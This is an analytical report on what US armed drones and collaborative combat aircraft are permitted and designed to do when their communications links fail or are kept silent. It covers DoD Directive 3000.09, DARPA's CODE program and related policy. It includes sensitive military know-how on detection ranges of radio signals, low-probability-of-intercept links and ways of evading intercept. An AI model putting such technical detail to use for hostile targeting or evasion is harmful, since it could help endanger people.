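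DARPA's public accounts of CODE contain no measured results. They omit the length of the communications outages, the share of objectives completed and the number of attacks on the wrong target. DARPA also published no comparison with the same missions flown under ordinary lost-link behavior, so readers cannot tell how much CODE improved on it. Public accounts of research demonstrations often leave out measurements, and DARPA may well have given the Navy detailed data. Still, Tousley had told Scharre that the greatest worry was whether anyone could test such systems well enough to quantify how far to trust them. Tousley also accepted that a swarm able to carry out a mission might carry it out against the wrong target.

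### Where the software went next

The Navy took over the CODE software in 2019. Naval Air Systems Command already had a repository of the algorithms and a laboratory for testing them, and it offered the rest of the Defense Department the software and its development tools.

General Atomics put CODE on a much faster aircraft, its jet-powered Avenger, in October 2020. GA-ASI (2020), the company's aircraft division, reported that the software controlled the Avenger's maneuvers for over two hours without traditional pilot input. The company had added behaviors that let a group of six aircraft, five of them virtual, coordinate a search for other aircraft. The operator used a small commercial computer to send the group objectives over a working data link. The flight showed that CODE could move to a jet and take on an air-to-air task, but it did not test loss of contact, as the Yuma test had. GA-ASI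 also said it had demonstrated separating flight-critical systems from mission systems, much as the Air Force now separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy.

The company called the Avenger a stand-in for Skyborg, an Air Force program developing software to control loyal wingmen. The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission* also treated the flight as support for the company's Skyborg work. But Skyborg had its own software. In October 2021, the program flew its "Skyborg autonomy core system" on two Avengers, according to AFRL's *Skyborg Demonstrates Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming at Orange Flag* (2021).

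CODE played a smaller role on another Avenger flight. GA-ASI's *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* describes using it, along with a government messaging standard, to connect an infrared sensor to a software agent trained by trial and error. The company, itself a supplier, argued that government standards such as CODE would make it quicker to add autonomy to collaborative combat aircraft, but this does not establish that any wingman carries CODE.

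CODE may also have influenced later programs through Raytheon, which finished the software for DARPA. In July 2023 Raytheon's parent company, RTX, moved its collaborative mission autonomy teams into another subsidiary, Collins Aerospace, according to Collins Aerospace's *Collaborative Mission Autonomy Program* (2024). Some of the people and ideas from CODE may therefore have reached the Collins software on General Atomics' wingman, but the public record doesn't show that the CODE software itself did.

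The same document, an entry for an industry award, describes a later program in which Collins Aerospace developed software for drones that team up with fighter pilots. The customer, an unnamed part of the Defense Department, allocated over $300 million, more than five times CODE's planned budget, but put no performance requirements for autonomy in the statement of work. It gave Collins a broad mission description, and Collins derived more than 1,800 system requirements while developing the software.

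## What must a US weapon do when it loses contact?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and DARPA quoted it in its instructions to CODE's developers. It binds the armed services and defense agencies, but it is an internal order, not a law, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a revision in January 2023.

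The directive covers the design, testing and use of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, including armed drones. It does not cover unarmed drones, so it does not limit what a reconnaissance drone does when its link fails.

### The sentence that disappeared

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contained one sentence about failed links, which applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not previously selected.

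The rule applied to the weapon's design, so a promise to use it carefully would not be enough. It covered degraded links as well as lost ones, so a weapon that received only occasional garbled messages was still subject to it. The aircraft could still attack preselected targets.

The sentence helped define which weapons could skip a review by senior officials, and a weapon meant to break the rule had to go through that review. A service that wanted a drone to choose its own targets when it lost contact therefore needed permission to do so but did not need the policy changed.

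The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the sentence. It mentions failing links only in the glossary, which lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the possible causes of weapon failure. The reason for the deletion is unclear. Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) annotates the most significant changes line by line but does not mention the deletion. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), a critical comparison of the two versions, does not mention it either.

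The drafters may have thought the sentence redundant. A semi-autonomous weapon is defined as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, with no exception for a lost link. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the radio fails is therefore not semi-autonomous.

I think the deletion still matters, because the old sentence gave testers something specific to check.

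Testers could cut or degrade the link and see whether the weapon attacked anything that nobody had picked. But the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to do. If a drone loses its link and ten minutes later its software mistakes a fuel truck for the launcher its operator chose, the drone is still semi-autonomous, because nobody intended the error. The department's general rules on testing and reliability would apply, but they require the department to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not to prevent a particular behavior.

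### An autonomous mode that switches on when the link fails

An aircraft might normally propose targets and wait for its operator to choose among them. If it lost contact for five minutes, its software would switch to a backup mode that allows it to attack any missile launcher of a listed type inside a marked area. Its maker might call it a semi-autonomous weapon with a backup that most missions will never use.

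Under the 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, an aircraft with an autonomous backup mode needs senior review, however rarely that mode switches on, because the aircraft is an autonomous weapon while in it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. Scharre reads the new wording the same way.

In 2023, the Department of Defense defined a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a model of tank. The maker therefore cannot argue that the operator selected the targets by listing their type before takeoff. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new version because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon.

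The table applies the 2023 rules to several things an aircraft might be designed to do while out of contact.

| Behavior out of contact | Type of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a launcher that an operator chose earlier | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack a particular convoy that an operator chose earlier | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Find a new launcher, then wait for an operator to choose it | Semi-autonomous | No |
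| Attack any launcher of a listed type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jam a radar that the software chose | Autonomous, but non-lethal | No |
| Shoot down a missile aimed at the aircraft | Autonomous | Probably |

Jamming does not need review because the department exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The 2023 version newly exempts "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets (equipment, not people). But such a weapon must be designed so that an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. An operator cannot do that without a link, so a self-defense mode meant for use out of contact would have trouble qualifying for the exemption.

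The word "intended" is again the weak point in these rules. The same software might run with or without the backup mode, depending on a setting loaded before takeoff, much like CODE's "pre-set mission rules". A program office could claim the exemption by stating that it does not intend to use the autonomous setting, even though the code is on board. However, the department requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders need approval to use or modify it outside the exemption, including to turn the setting on during a war.

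### Who approves an autonomous weapon?

The weapon needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, when a program moves from maturing its technology to engineering a product. It needs further approval before the military puts it into operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

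Before development, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check for plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action. Before fielding, they want to see the test results, a completed legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the software quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Realistic testing of a drone built for jammed airspace ought to include jamming, but the directive does not specify how long a communications outage the weapon must handle or how often it must succeed.

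Early research does not need this review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. A research program like CODE can therefore test autonomous attacks on simulated targets, while a service that wants to build a weapon with the same behavior must seek approval.

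If an approved weapon is modified, it needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This could matter for collaborative combat aircraft because the Air Force wants to be able to change their mission autonomy easily. An update that improves how an aircraft searches might not need a new review, but one that adds a new class of targets probably would.

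The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the three reviewing officials requested a waiver together, and the waiver could not remove the legal review. Since 2023, any one of the four officials involved can request a waiver. The new waiver paragraph no longer exempts the legal review, but a separate section still requires the services to conduct one. Scharre describes the waiver as effectively an escape clause from the whole approval process. The waiver does not cover the directive's limits on where and for how long a weapon may attack.

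Outsiders cannot tell how the review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2023 the department refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still largely unforthcoming three years later. The department may have approved a drone that chooses targets when cut off, rejected one, or never received a request.

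### Stop or ask

A weapon must keep its attacks within limits that match what its commander and operator intended, whether or not it needs senior review. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The Department of Defense's 2012 rule covered only time limits. The 2023 version adds geographic area and other relevant constraints.

An aircraft that has lost its link cannot receive new permission, so it must break off an attack when the target leaves the limits its operator set. Suppose an operator chooses a launcher and allows 30 minutes to attack it inside a box 20 kilometers on each side. The link fails at minute 5, and the launcher drives out of the box at minute 22. The aircraft must then break off, even though a person chose that launcher. If contact returns at minute 26, the operator can enlarge the box. Until then, the aircraft can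 keep watching the launcher or fly home, because the rule restricts attacks, not flight.

Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The directive sets no maximum, however, so a commander who intends a drone to hunt for twelve hours across 50,000 square kilometers has still set a limit.

The aircraft also needs an accurate estimate of its position. If the enemy jams GPS as well and that estimate drifts by two kilometers, the aircraft could attack outside the permitted area while its software calculates that it is inside. A careful designer would shrink the permitted area as the uncertainty grows. The directive's general demand for robust design supports this approach, but the directive includes no specific rule about navigation errors.

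### Does US policy require a human in the loop?

People often say that US policy requires a "human in the loop", usually meaning that a person approves each attack. Officials have encouraged this belief. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official as saying that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

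The directive contains no such requirement, and the services can get autonomous weapons approved through its senior review. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

The official's statement is true only in the looser sense that a person decides to activate the weapon and people in the chain of command remain responsible for what it does. But that would also be true of a drone that someone launches and that picks its own target after hours without contact.

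The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". People can exercise that judgment by approving a particular attack, or by choosing the area, target types and time limit before takeoff. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Some flexibility may be justified, because a weapon that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than one that hunts vehicles near a town. But it leaves reviewers to decide in private how much human judgment before launch can make up for the lack of it afterwards.

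### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Previously, the department had to reissue, update or cancel the directive only every ten years.

The update was due September 3. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treated it as still pending in late July. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. It is unknown whether the department plans to restore the sentence on lost communications.

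The memorandum has no provision on lost communications either, but it requires the department to adopt AI that is "controllable". The White House defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that for an aircraft while its link is down. A strict reading of the requirement would therefore count against any AI-driven weapon meant to attack out of contact. A looser reading would allow such weapons, because people would need this ability only over the life of the system. The updated directive has to be consistent with the memorandum, so its drafters may have to choose between these readings.

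They must also decide what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This would matter when, in a group of drones, an unarmed scout chooses the target and another aircraft fires, because the current directive excludes unarmed platforms.

The memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which worries some members of Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, was less concerned and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. But he also saw a chance for Congress to codify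 the human role in decisions to use force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by revising the directive. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, which would help investigators reconstruct an attack that nobody could watch.

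The draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these weapons work against adaptive opponents, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The bill's effect on an aircraft out of contact depends on what Congress means by supervision. If a weapon only has to allow supervision while a link exists, a drone could comply and still attack when cut off. If a person must be able to intervene throughout every attack, the bill would prohibit even attacks on preselected targets once the link is lost, and the Pentagon has allowed such attacks since 2012. As of July 2026, these provisions were in a committee draft that the full Senate and the House could still change or remove.

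## Why would a combat drone keep silent when nobody is jamming it?

The operators of a stealthy drone may choose not to use a working link because transmitting can reveal the aircraft. Its shape and coatings reduce the radar energy it reflects, but they do not hide signals from its own antenna. Air Force Materiel Command quotes Mike Therrien, then head of an Air Force airborne networking division, on stealth aircraft in defended airspace: "As soon as I talk, I give myself away."

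Limiting radio and radar transmissions to avoid detection is called emissions control, or EMCON. The practice is older than stealth, but ADBR's *Advanced Data Links* describes a newer difficulty, which is that aircraft such as the F-22 and F-35 need a great deal of data over links as hard to detect as their airframes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Drill Emission Control Main Battery* lists the drawbacks of silence, which include losing communication channels and, with the radar off, losing sight of what is nearby.

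Russia and China each have several mobile systems that can find the direction of a radio signal, according to the U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*. Two of these systems in different places can locate a transmitter by finding where their bearings cross. In a RAND study for the Air Force, *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, Ghashghai (2004) warned that fighters, bombers and smaller drones run a higher risk than high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft when they send large amounts of data, because they fly closer to enemy receivers. The receivers transmit nothing, so they are hard to find and destroy.

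### Receiving without answering

A drone can receive a message without revealing itself. The enemy may detect the sender, but the sender can be a satellite or a distant aircraft. The F-22 can already receive but not transmit over Link 16, the standard data network of US and NATO aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-22 and the F-35 Are Struggling to Talk to Each Other*.

When a drone keeps silent, its operator can send orders but cannot see what the aircraft sees. This is the opposite of the fault in which a crew still gets video but cannot send commands.

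| What the operator wants to do | Link jammed in both directions | Drone silent but still receiving |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the drone | Impossible | Possible, but without confirmation |
| Give it a new target | Impossible | Possible, if another sensor has found the target |
| See what its camera sees | Impossible | Only if the drone breaks silence |
| Answer its request to attack | Impossible | Only if the drone breaks silence to ask |

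A person can therefore still choose targets after the drone stops transmitting. If a satellite spots a launcher 40 minutes into the flight, a person can select it as the target and send the drone its coordinates. But if a bus is parked beside the launcher when the drone arrives, that person will not know, because the drone is not sending anything back.

Silence can also conceal a real failure. If the enemy jams the drone's receiver and the operator then sends a recall, the order won't arrive, and the operator won't notice because no reply is expected. One remedy would be for headquarters to broadcast a short signal every few minutes. A drone that missed several in a row would treat itself as cut off, and its permission to attack could lapse.

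### How far away can someone hear it?

Engineers compare the distance at which an enemy can detect a signal with the distance at which the intended receiver can use it. Mills, in *Detectability Models and Waveform Design for Multiple Access Low-Probability-of-Intercept Networks*, a 1994 doctoral dissertation, derives the relationship from the standard equation for a radio signal spreading through free space. Turned around and slightly condensed, it is:

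Rᵢ / Rᵤ = √[ (Gᵢ / Gᵤ) × (Hᵢ / Hᵤ) × (Lᵤ / Lᵢ) × (Sᵤ / Sᵢ) ]

The subscript i stands for the interceptor and u for the intended user.

- R is the greatest distance at which each can do its job: detecting the signal for the interceptor, reading it for the user.
- G is the gain of the drone's antenna toward each of them, meaning how strongly it concentrates its power in that direction.
- H is the gain of each one's own antenna toward the drone.
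- L is the loss on each path from rain and water vapor.
- S is the weakest received power with which each can manage. It depends on the noise in the receiver and on how far the signal must stand out above it.

A small ratio is good for the drone. The square root appears because received power falls with the square of distance. The drone's transmitting power cancels out because a stronger signal increases the range to both receivers by the same factor.

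Suppose the intended receiver can use the signal at 200 kilometers, and an enemy has equally good equipment and the same weather. In the main beam, the enemy can also detect the signal at 200 kilometers. To the side, the drone's antenna radiates 30 decibels less. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power, so Gᵢ / Gᵤ is 1/1,000, and its square root is about 1/32. A listener to the side therefore has to come within about 6 kilometers to detect the signal, and can cover only a thousandth of the area.

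The enemy could extend those 6 kilometers to about 63 by using an antenna with 20 decibels more gain, but that antenna would cover less of the sky at a time and might miss a short transmission. Mills points out that an interceptor often needs less signal than the intended receiver does, because it only has to establish that somebody is transmitting. If it does not need to know which aircraft is transmitting, it can add up the energy from all of them, so six drones exchanging quiet messages may be easier to detect than one.

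*Sensing Security Oriented OFDM-ISAC Against Multi-Intercept Threats* (2025) models a reconnaissance aircraft that looks for repeating patterns in a signal as well as its power. The simple range formula does not account for these patterns.

A lower data rate also lets a drone transmit with less power, because the power a receiver needs is proportional to the rate. If a drone sends 10 kilobits per second instead of 10 megabits and lowers its power to match, it cuts the listener's range by another factor of 32, provided the listener needs as strong a signal as before. A line of text is therefore much safer to send than video, but it gives the operator as little evidence as a badly degraded link does.

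### Ways to transmit quietly

A low-probability-of-intercept link is designed to be hard for outsiders to detect. The F-22 uses one called the Intra-Flight Data Link, and the F-35 uses another, the Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL). Link 16, by contrast, broadcasts in all directions. In November 2008 the Pentagon's acquisition office ordered the Air Force and Navy to adopt MADL on their stealth aircraft, partly to stop each program from developing its own solution. The F-22's link and MADL do not work together, so a wingman meant to fly quietly with both fighters would need both links or a translator.

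A link that resists jamming is not necessarily hard to detect. Prescott (1993), in *Performance Metrics for Low Probability of Intercept Communication Systems*, explains that a jam-resistant link should deliver much more signal than the receiver needs, while a covert one should deliver the bare minimum. An antenna that turns a blind spot toward a jammer does nothing to hide its own transmissions. ASDNews' *GA-ASI and BAE Collaborate on Autonomous Electronic Warfare* (2024) describes operators commanding a payload on an Avenger drone over "secure, jam-resistant" Link 16, but this is not evidence that they could have done so undetected.

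Directional antennas have to be large to work well. In one of Ghashghai's examples, a link with a 256-element antenna at each end can carry 10 megabits per second over 250 kilometers. Reducing the side radiation to 25 decibels below the main beam, while keeping that beam reasonably narrow, takes 512 elements. The main beam also has to miss the ground, where the study assumed all the listeners were. Two aircraft at an altitude of 6 kilometers and up to 250 kilometers apart would need a beam less than 3 degrees wide, which Ghashghai considers impractical. A relay flying much higher helps because the drone can point its beam upward, but an enemy aircraft could fly into that beam.

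Another approach is to scramble the signal that leaks out to the sides. *Low-probability of Intercept/Detect (LPI/LPD) Secure Communications Using Antenna Arrays* (2024) reports an experiment in which a receiver in the main beam got fewer than one bit in a million wrong, while receivers off to the side got about half wrong, no better than guessing. Scrambling protects the message, but a listener might still notice the transmission.

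A drone can also make its transmissions harder to detect by keeping them short, because a simple intercept receiver collects energy over time. In Ghashghai's calculations, cutting a transmission from 10 seconds to 10 milliseconds raises the signal strength a listener needs by almost 15 decibels, which reduces the listener's range to about a fifth. Ten milliseconds is long enough to send a command message. At 10 megabits per second, it would also be long enough to send a 12.5-kilobyte picture, about the size Scharre thought would let a person recognize a military vehicle, although the high data rate would require more power.

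Laser links have very narrow beams and little side radiation. Ghashghai rated them the most robust links above about 12 kilometers, but clouds absorb the beams at lower altitudes, and both aircraft have to keep their beams on each other despite vibration.

Some of these techniques need the receiver to reply. With the power control that Prescott describes, a radio raises its transmission power until the receiver acknowledges the message. A silent drone sends no acknowledgment, so a headquarters calling it has to guess how much power is enough.

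### What stealthy drone programs planned

The *System Capability Document* for the Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle, an early US requirement for a stealthy combat drone, described an aircraft that could attack air defenses some time after 2010. The government wanted the drone to "eliminate, reduce, mask, or diffuse any or all electronic emissions" and to have antennas that would not compromise its stealth. But the document listed the limit on emissions as a desired feature, and it also called for a low-capacity two-way link that could carry acknowledgments of messages. It did not specify when the aircraft should go silent or for how long.

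The requirement was firmer about weapons, stating that all lethal operations "shall require prior human authorization". Once authorized, however, the drone should be able to attack pop-up threats by itself. Before the drone went silent, a person could therefore authorize attacks on air defenses that nobody had yet seen. Under the Pentagon's current definitions, a drone that chose those targets would be an autonomous weapon. The government also wanted operators to be able to change the target until weapon release, which would require the drone to be receiving messages at that moment.

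The carrier flights of the Navy's X-47B are not evidence of how a combat drone would manage without transmitting. Northrop Grumman's *X-47B UCAS* describes two aircraft built to demonstrate that a tailless drone could take off from and land on a carrier. They had a stealthy shape but no operational stealth coatings, according to Defense Industry Daily's *UCLASS to be Descoped for CBARS Conversion AKA MQ-25 Stingray*.

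The Navy intended to follow the X-47B with an operational aircraft under a program called UCLASS, but it was divided over the aircraft's purpose. Robert Martinage, a former Navy official, testified at a 2014 hearing that the draft requirement reportedly called for about 14 hours of flight without refueling, so that the drone could keep watch around the carrier (House Armed Services Committee, *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) Requirements Assessment*, 2015). He argued that this would permanently sacrifice the survivability and payload needed to strike defended targets from a carrier perhaps 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometers) away.

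A drone that keeps watch for a carrier has to radio back often, while one trying to evade air defenses has good reason to stay silent. CSBA's *Navy Program at Center of Drone Survivability Debate* reports that UCLASS did have long-term requirements for missions deep in enemy territory. But the requirements process was classified, and the Navy eventually cut the program back to a refueling drone, the MQ-25. The War Zone's *Navy Wants 1000 Mile Combat Radius for Carrier Based Tactical Drone Fleets* reports that the Navy has since asked industry about carrier drones with a 1,000-mile combat radius, which it wants to work with its existing control systems.

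Even less is public about the RQ-170 Sentinel, the Air Force's stealthy reconnaissance drone. The Air Force does not appear to have disclosed when the drone transmits or what it does while silent.

The public evidence on current wingmen mostly concerns radar silence. On February 24, 2026, General Atomics and the Air Force flew an MQ-20 Avenger, a stand-in for a collaborative combat aircraft, that located airborne targets with an infrared sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate autonomy at exercise using IR sensing* (2026). Infrared sensors only receive, so the test is good evidence that a drone can search without switching on a radar. But Inside Unmanned Systems' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Passive IR-Based Autonomy* adds that the exercise used a pilot's control interface to manage the drone's behavior. This suggests that the drone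 had a working link for at least part of the flight, so the test is only weak evidence that it can operate without its radio.

General Atomics expects combat drones to search by themselves and "burst-transmit only when necessary", according to Mobility Engineering's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*. The drones would alert people when they detect particular military units under conditions set in advance, and only a human would authorize them to fire. This is a manufacturer's vision, not a government requirement or a test result.

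### Is silence as good a reason to delegate as jamming?

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that is about to exceed its limits to stop or request operator input. A drone keeping silent under emission control (EMCON) can still do either, though transmitting a request puts it at some risk, whereas a jammed drone can only stop.

A commander can also weigh the risk of letting the drone transmit a question. In a hypothetical case where one radio burst carries a 2 percent chance of losing a $30 million aircraft, the expected cost is $600,000, which may be well worth accepting to avoid hitting the wrong vehicle. The argument for silence should be weaker still if the aircraft is attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it. The risk is greater if the burst would also expose a nearby crewed fighter or give away a larger raid.

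The 2 percent would be hard to estimate in a real war. Mills observes that people usually know when someone is jamming them but not when someone is intercepting their signals. A commander whose drones have sent 50 bursts without a loss cannot tell whether the enemy missed the bursts or is using them to plot the drones' positions.

Supporters of more delegation can fairly reply that a drone is most likely to need approval close to enemy defenses, where transmitting is most dangerous. This is a serious problem for a drone that has to wait near its target or attack several targets in turn, but less so for one making a single attack. Firing a missile may reveal that drone anyway, so a short transmission a few seconds earlier adds little risk.

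The rules for breaking silence are part of the engagement decision. Software that alerts a person only under certain conditions also determines which possible targets that person never hears about. Commanders can limit this by requiring the drone to transmit before it attacks any emergent target. If they forbid it to transmit but still let it attack such targets, they have voluntarily delegated the decision to attack to the drone.

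A drone that is silent by choice can still break silence to ask for approval, so silence is a weaker reason than jamming for letting it choose what to attack. When it does ask, it may find that the enemy is jamming the link. Commanders need to decide before takeoff whether it should then hold its fire.

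## What is a collaborative combat aircraft asked to do out of contact?

The US Air Force says its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) will release weapons only when a person decides they should. It has said much less about what the aircraft must do when they cannot reach that person. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave the clearest public answer in September 2024, as reported in Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024). Kendall said the service would not have aircraft "doing engagements uncontrolled", so they would return to base by default if they lost communications.

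Kendall did not welcome that outcome, because it takes the aircraft out of the fight. His remedy was a dependable link. He wanted whoever controls an armed wingman to have line-of-sight communications with it, meaning a direct radio path that neither terrain nor the curve of the Earth blocks. No senior official appears to have publicly confirmed or withdrawn the return-to-base default since then. Kendall's description of it was a spoken remark, so it does not establish what the contracts require.

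### What the Air Force has disclosed

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force ordered both competing aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A, into production for Increment 1, the first stage of the program. Their prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The order covers three lots and at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The service has since announced a goal of 500 by 2032, Stassis reports.

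In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service stated that both designs "meet rigorous mission requirements". It has not published those requirements, but official statements and press reports give away a few of them:

- The main mission of the first fleet is air-to-air combat, according to Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.
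- The F-22 is the "threshold platform", so it will be the first fighter paired with the drones, as D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, explains.
- All mission software must comply with a government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).
- A human operator decides on every weapon release.

None of these specifies how long the aircraft must manage without its operator, what counts as a lost link, or which task to continue.

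The rule on weapon release is firm, but the wording around it is hard to apply to an aircraft that is out of contact. When the U.S. Air Force announced Anduril's missile test in July 2026, it said that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator keeps command and control "at all times". General Dale White, who oversees the program, said in the same announcement that such tests show the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the pilot picks the target and gives the order, and the aircraft then works out how to get into position and fire. But the operator cannot keep command and control at all times if the link drops, even if the aircraft flies straight home.

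The rule is also stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. The Air Force could therefore relax the rule for a later version and seek approval, without a change to Pentagon policy.

### Later increments, the Navy and the Marines

Nine undisclosed companies have early development contracts for Increment 2, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). Up to six designs could go forward, and this phase could end by May 2027 (Novelly, *Up to six designs could move ahead*, 2026). The Air Force had still not released firm requirements in June 2026, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*.

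In its draft of the annual defense bill, the House Armed Services Committee wrote that future collaborative combat aircraft may need the range, speed and electrical power to fly from the continental United States to a war zone by themselves, partly because Chinese missiles threaten bases in the western Pacific. An aircraft on such a flight would spend hours out of direct radio range of any fighter or ground station, so it would need either a satellite link or enough flight autonomy to cross an ocean unsupervised. An ocean crossing is much easier to delegate than an attack, but a simple rule to turn back whenever contact ends would not work well halfway across the Pacific.

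The Marine Corps expects its first wingmen, Kratos MQ-58 Valkyries, in 2029, while TWZ describes the Navy's program as still in its infancy. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a December 11, 2025 demonstration at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, the Navy's second on coordinating several autonomous aircraft. Two jet-powered target drones, standing in for wingmen, flew with Shield AI's Hivemind software. ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy* (2026) reports that a virtual F/A-18 fighter led the mission and directed the drones to defend patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The Navy wants its wingmen to work in "contested environments", but that phrase does not specify what they must do when the link fails.

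### Who writes the lost-link behavior?

A-GRA is the government-owned architecture that lets the Air Force buy flight autonomy and mission autonomy separately. Any compliant mission software should run on any compliant aircraft.

On February 24, 2026, a YFQ-44A switched mission software in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The aircraft took off and flew to a designated point under its flight autonomy. Hivemind then flew a set of test tasks, and Anduril's own mission software, Lattice, flew the same tasks before the aircraft landed. The flight is good evidence that two companies' software can take turns on one airframe. Neither Anduril nor the Air Force has described what the aircraft would have done if its operator had lost contact during a handover.

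The Air Force has put six companies in its pool of mission software suppliers: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing in two six-month rounds to supply the first fleet. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, but it can buy licenses from any of the six companies over six years.

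Under this arrangement, the lost-link behavior could be in either the flight software or the mission software. If it is in the flight software, the aircraft's manufacturer writes it, and it stays the same whichever mission software is aboard. If it is in the mission software, several companies might write different versions. An FQ-44A might then go home after losing contact one day but keep patrolling in the same situation the next, because someone had changed the mission software overnight.

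Public descriptions of A-GRA do not specify how the flight software and mission software divide responsibility when the link fails. A sensible division would be for the flight software to guarantee a safe return and the mission software to decide what to do until then. The designers would still need a rule for conflicts between the two. Suppose the link fails and the mission software plans to continue the patrol for ten more minutes, but the flight software calculates that the aircraft must leave in six to have enough fuel to get home. The flight software should take priority, because its job is to keep the aircraft from crashing. It is less clear which should take priority if fuel is plentiful and the conflict is over whether the mission is still worth the risk.

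The Air Force, as the buyer, presumably approves both pieces of software, but it will have difficulty keeping up with the changes. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the purchase, said the program should be able to respond to operators "every single day". A lost-link test on one version is only weak evidence about the next, so testers would have to repeat it after any update that might affect lost-link behavior.

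The contract could also influence what the aircraft does out of contact. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs, which it will judge partly on combat performance. Software that sends the aircraft home whenever contact is interrupted may look worse on that measure than software that keeps it fighting. Suppliers would then have a reason to make their aircraft take more risks out of contact, unless the Air Force sets one rule for all of them.

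### From an order to a shot

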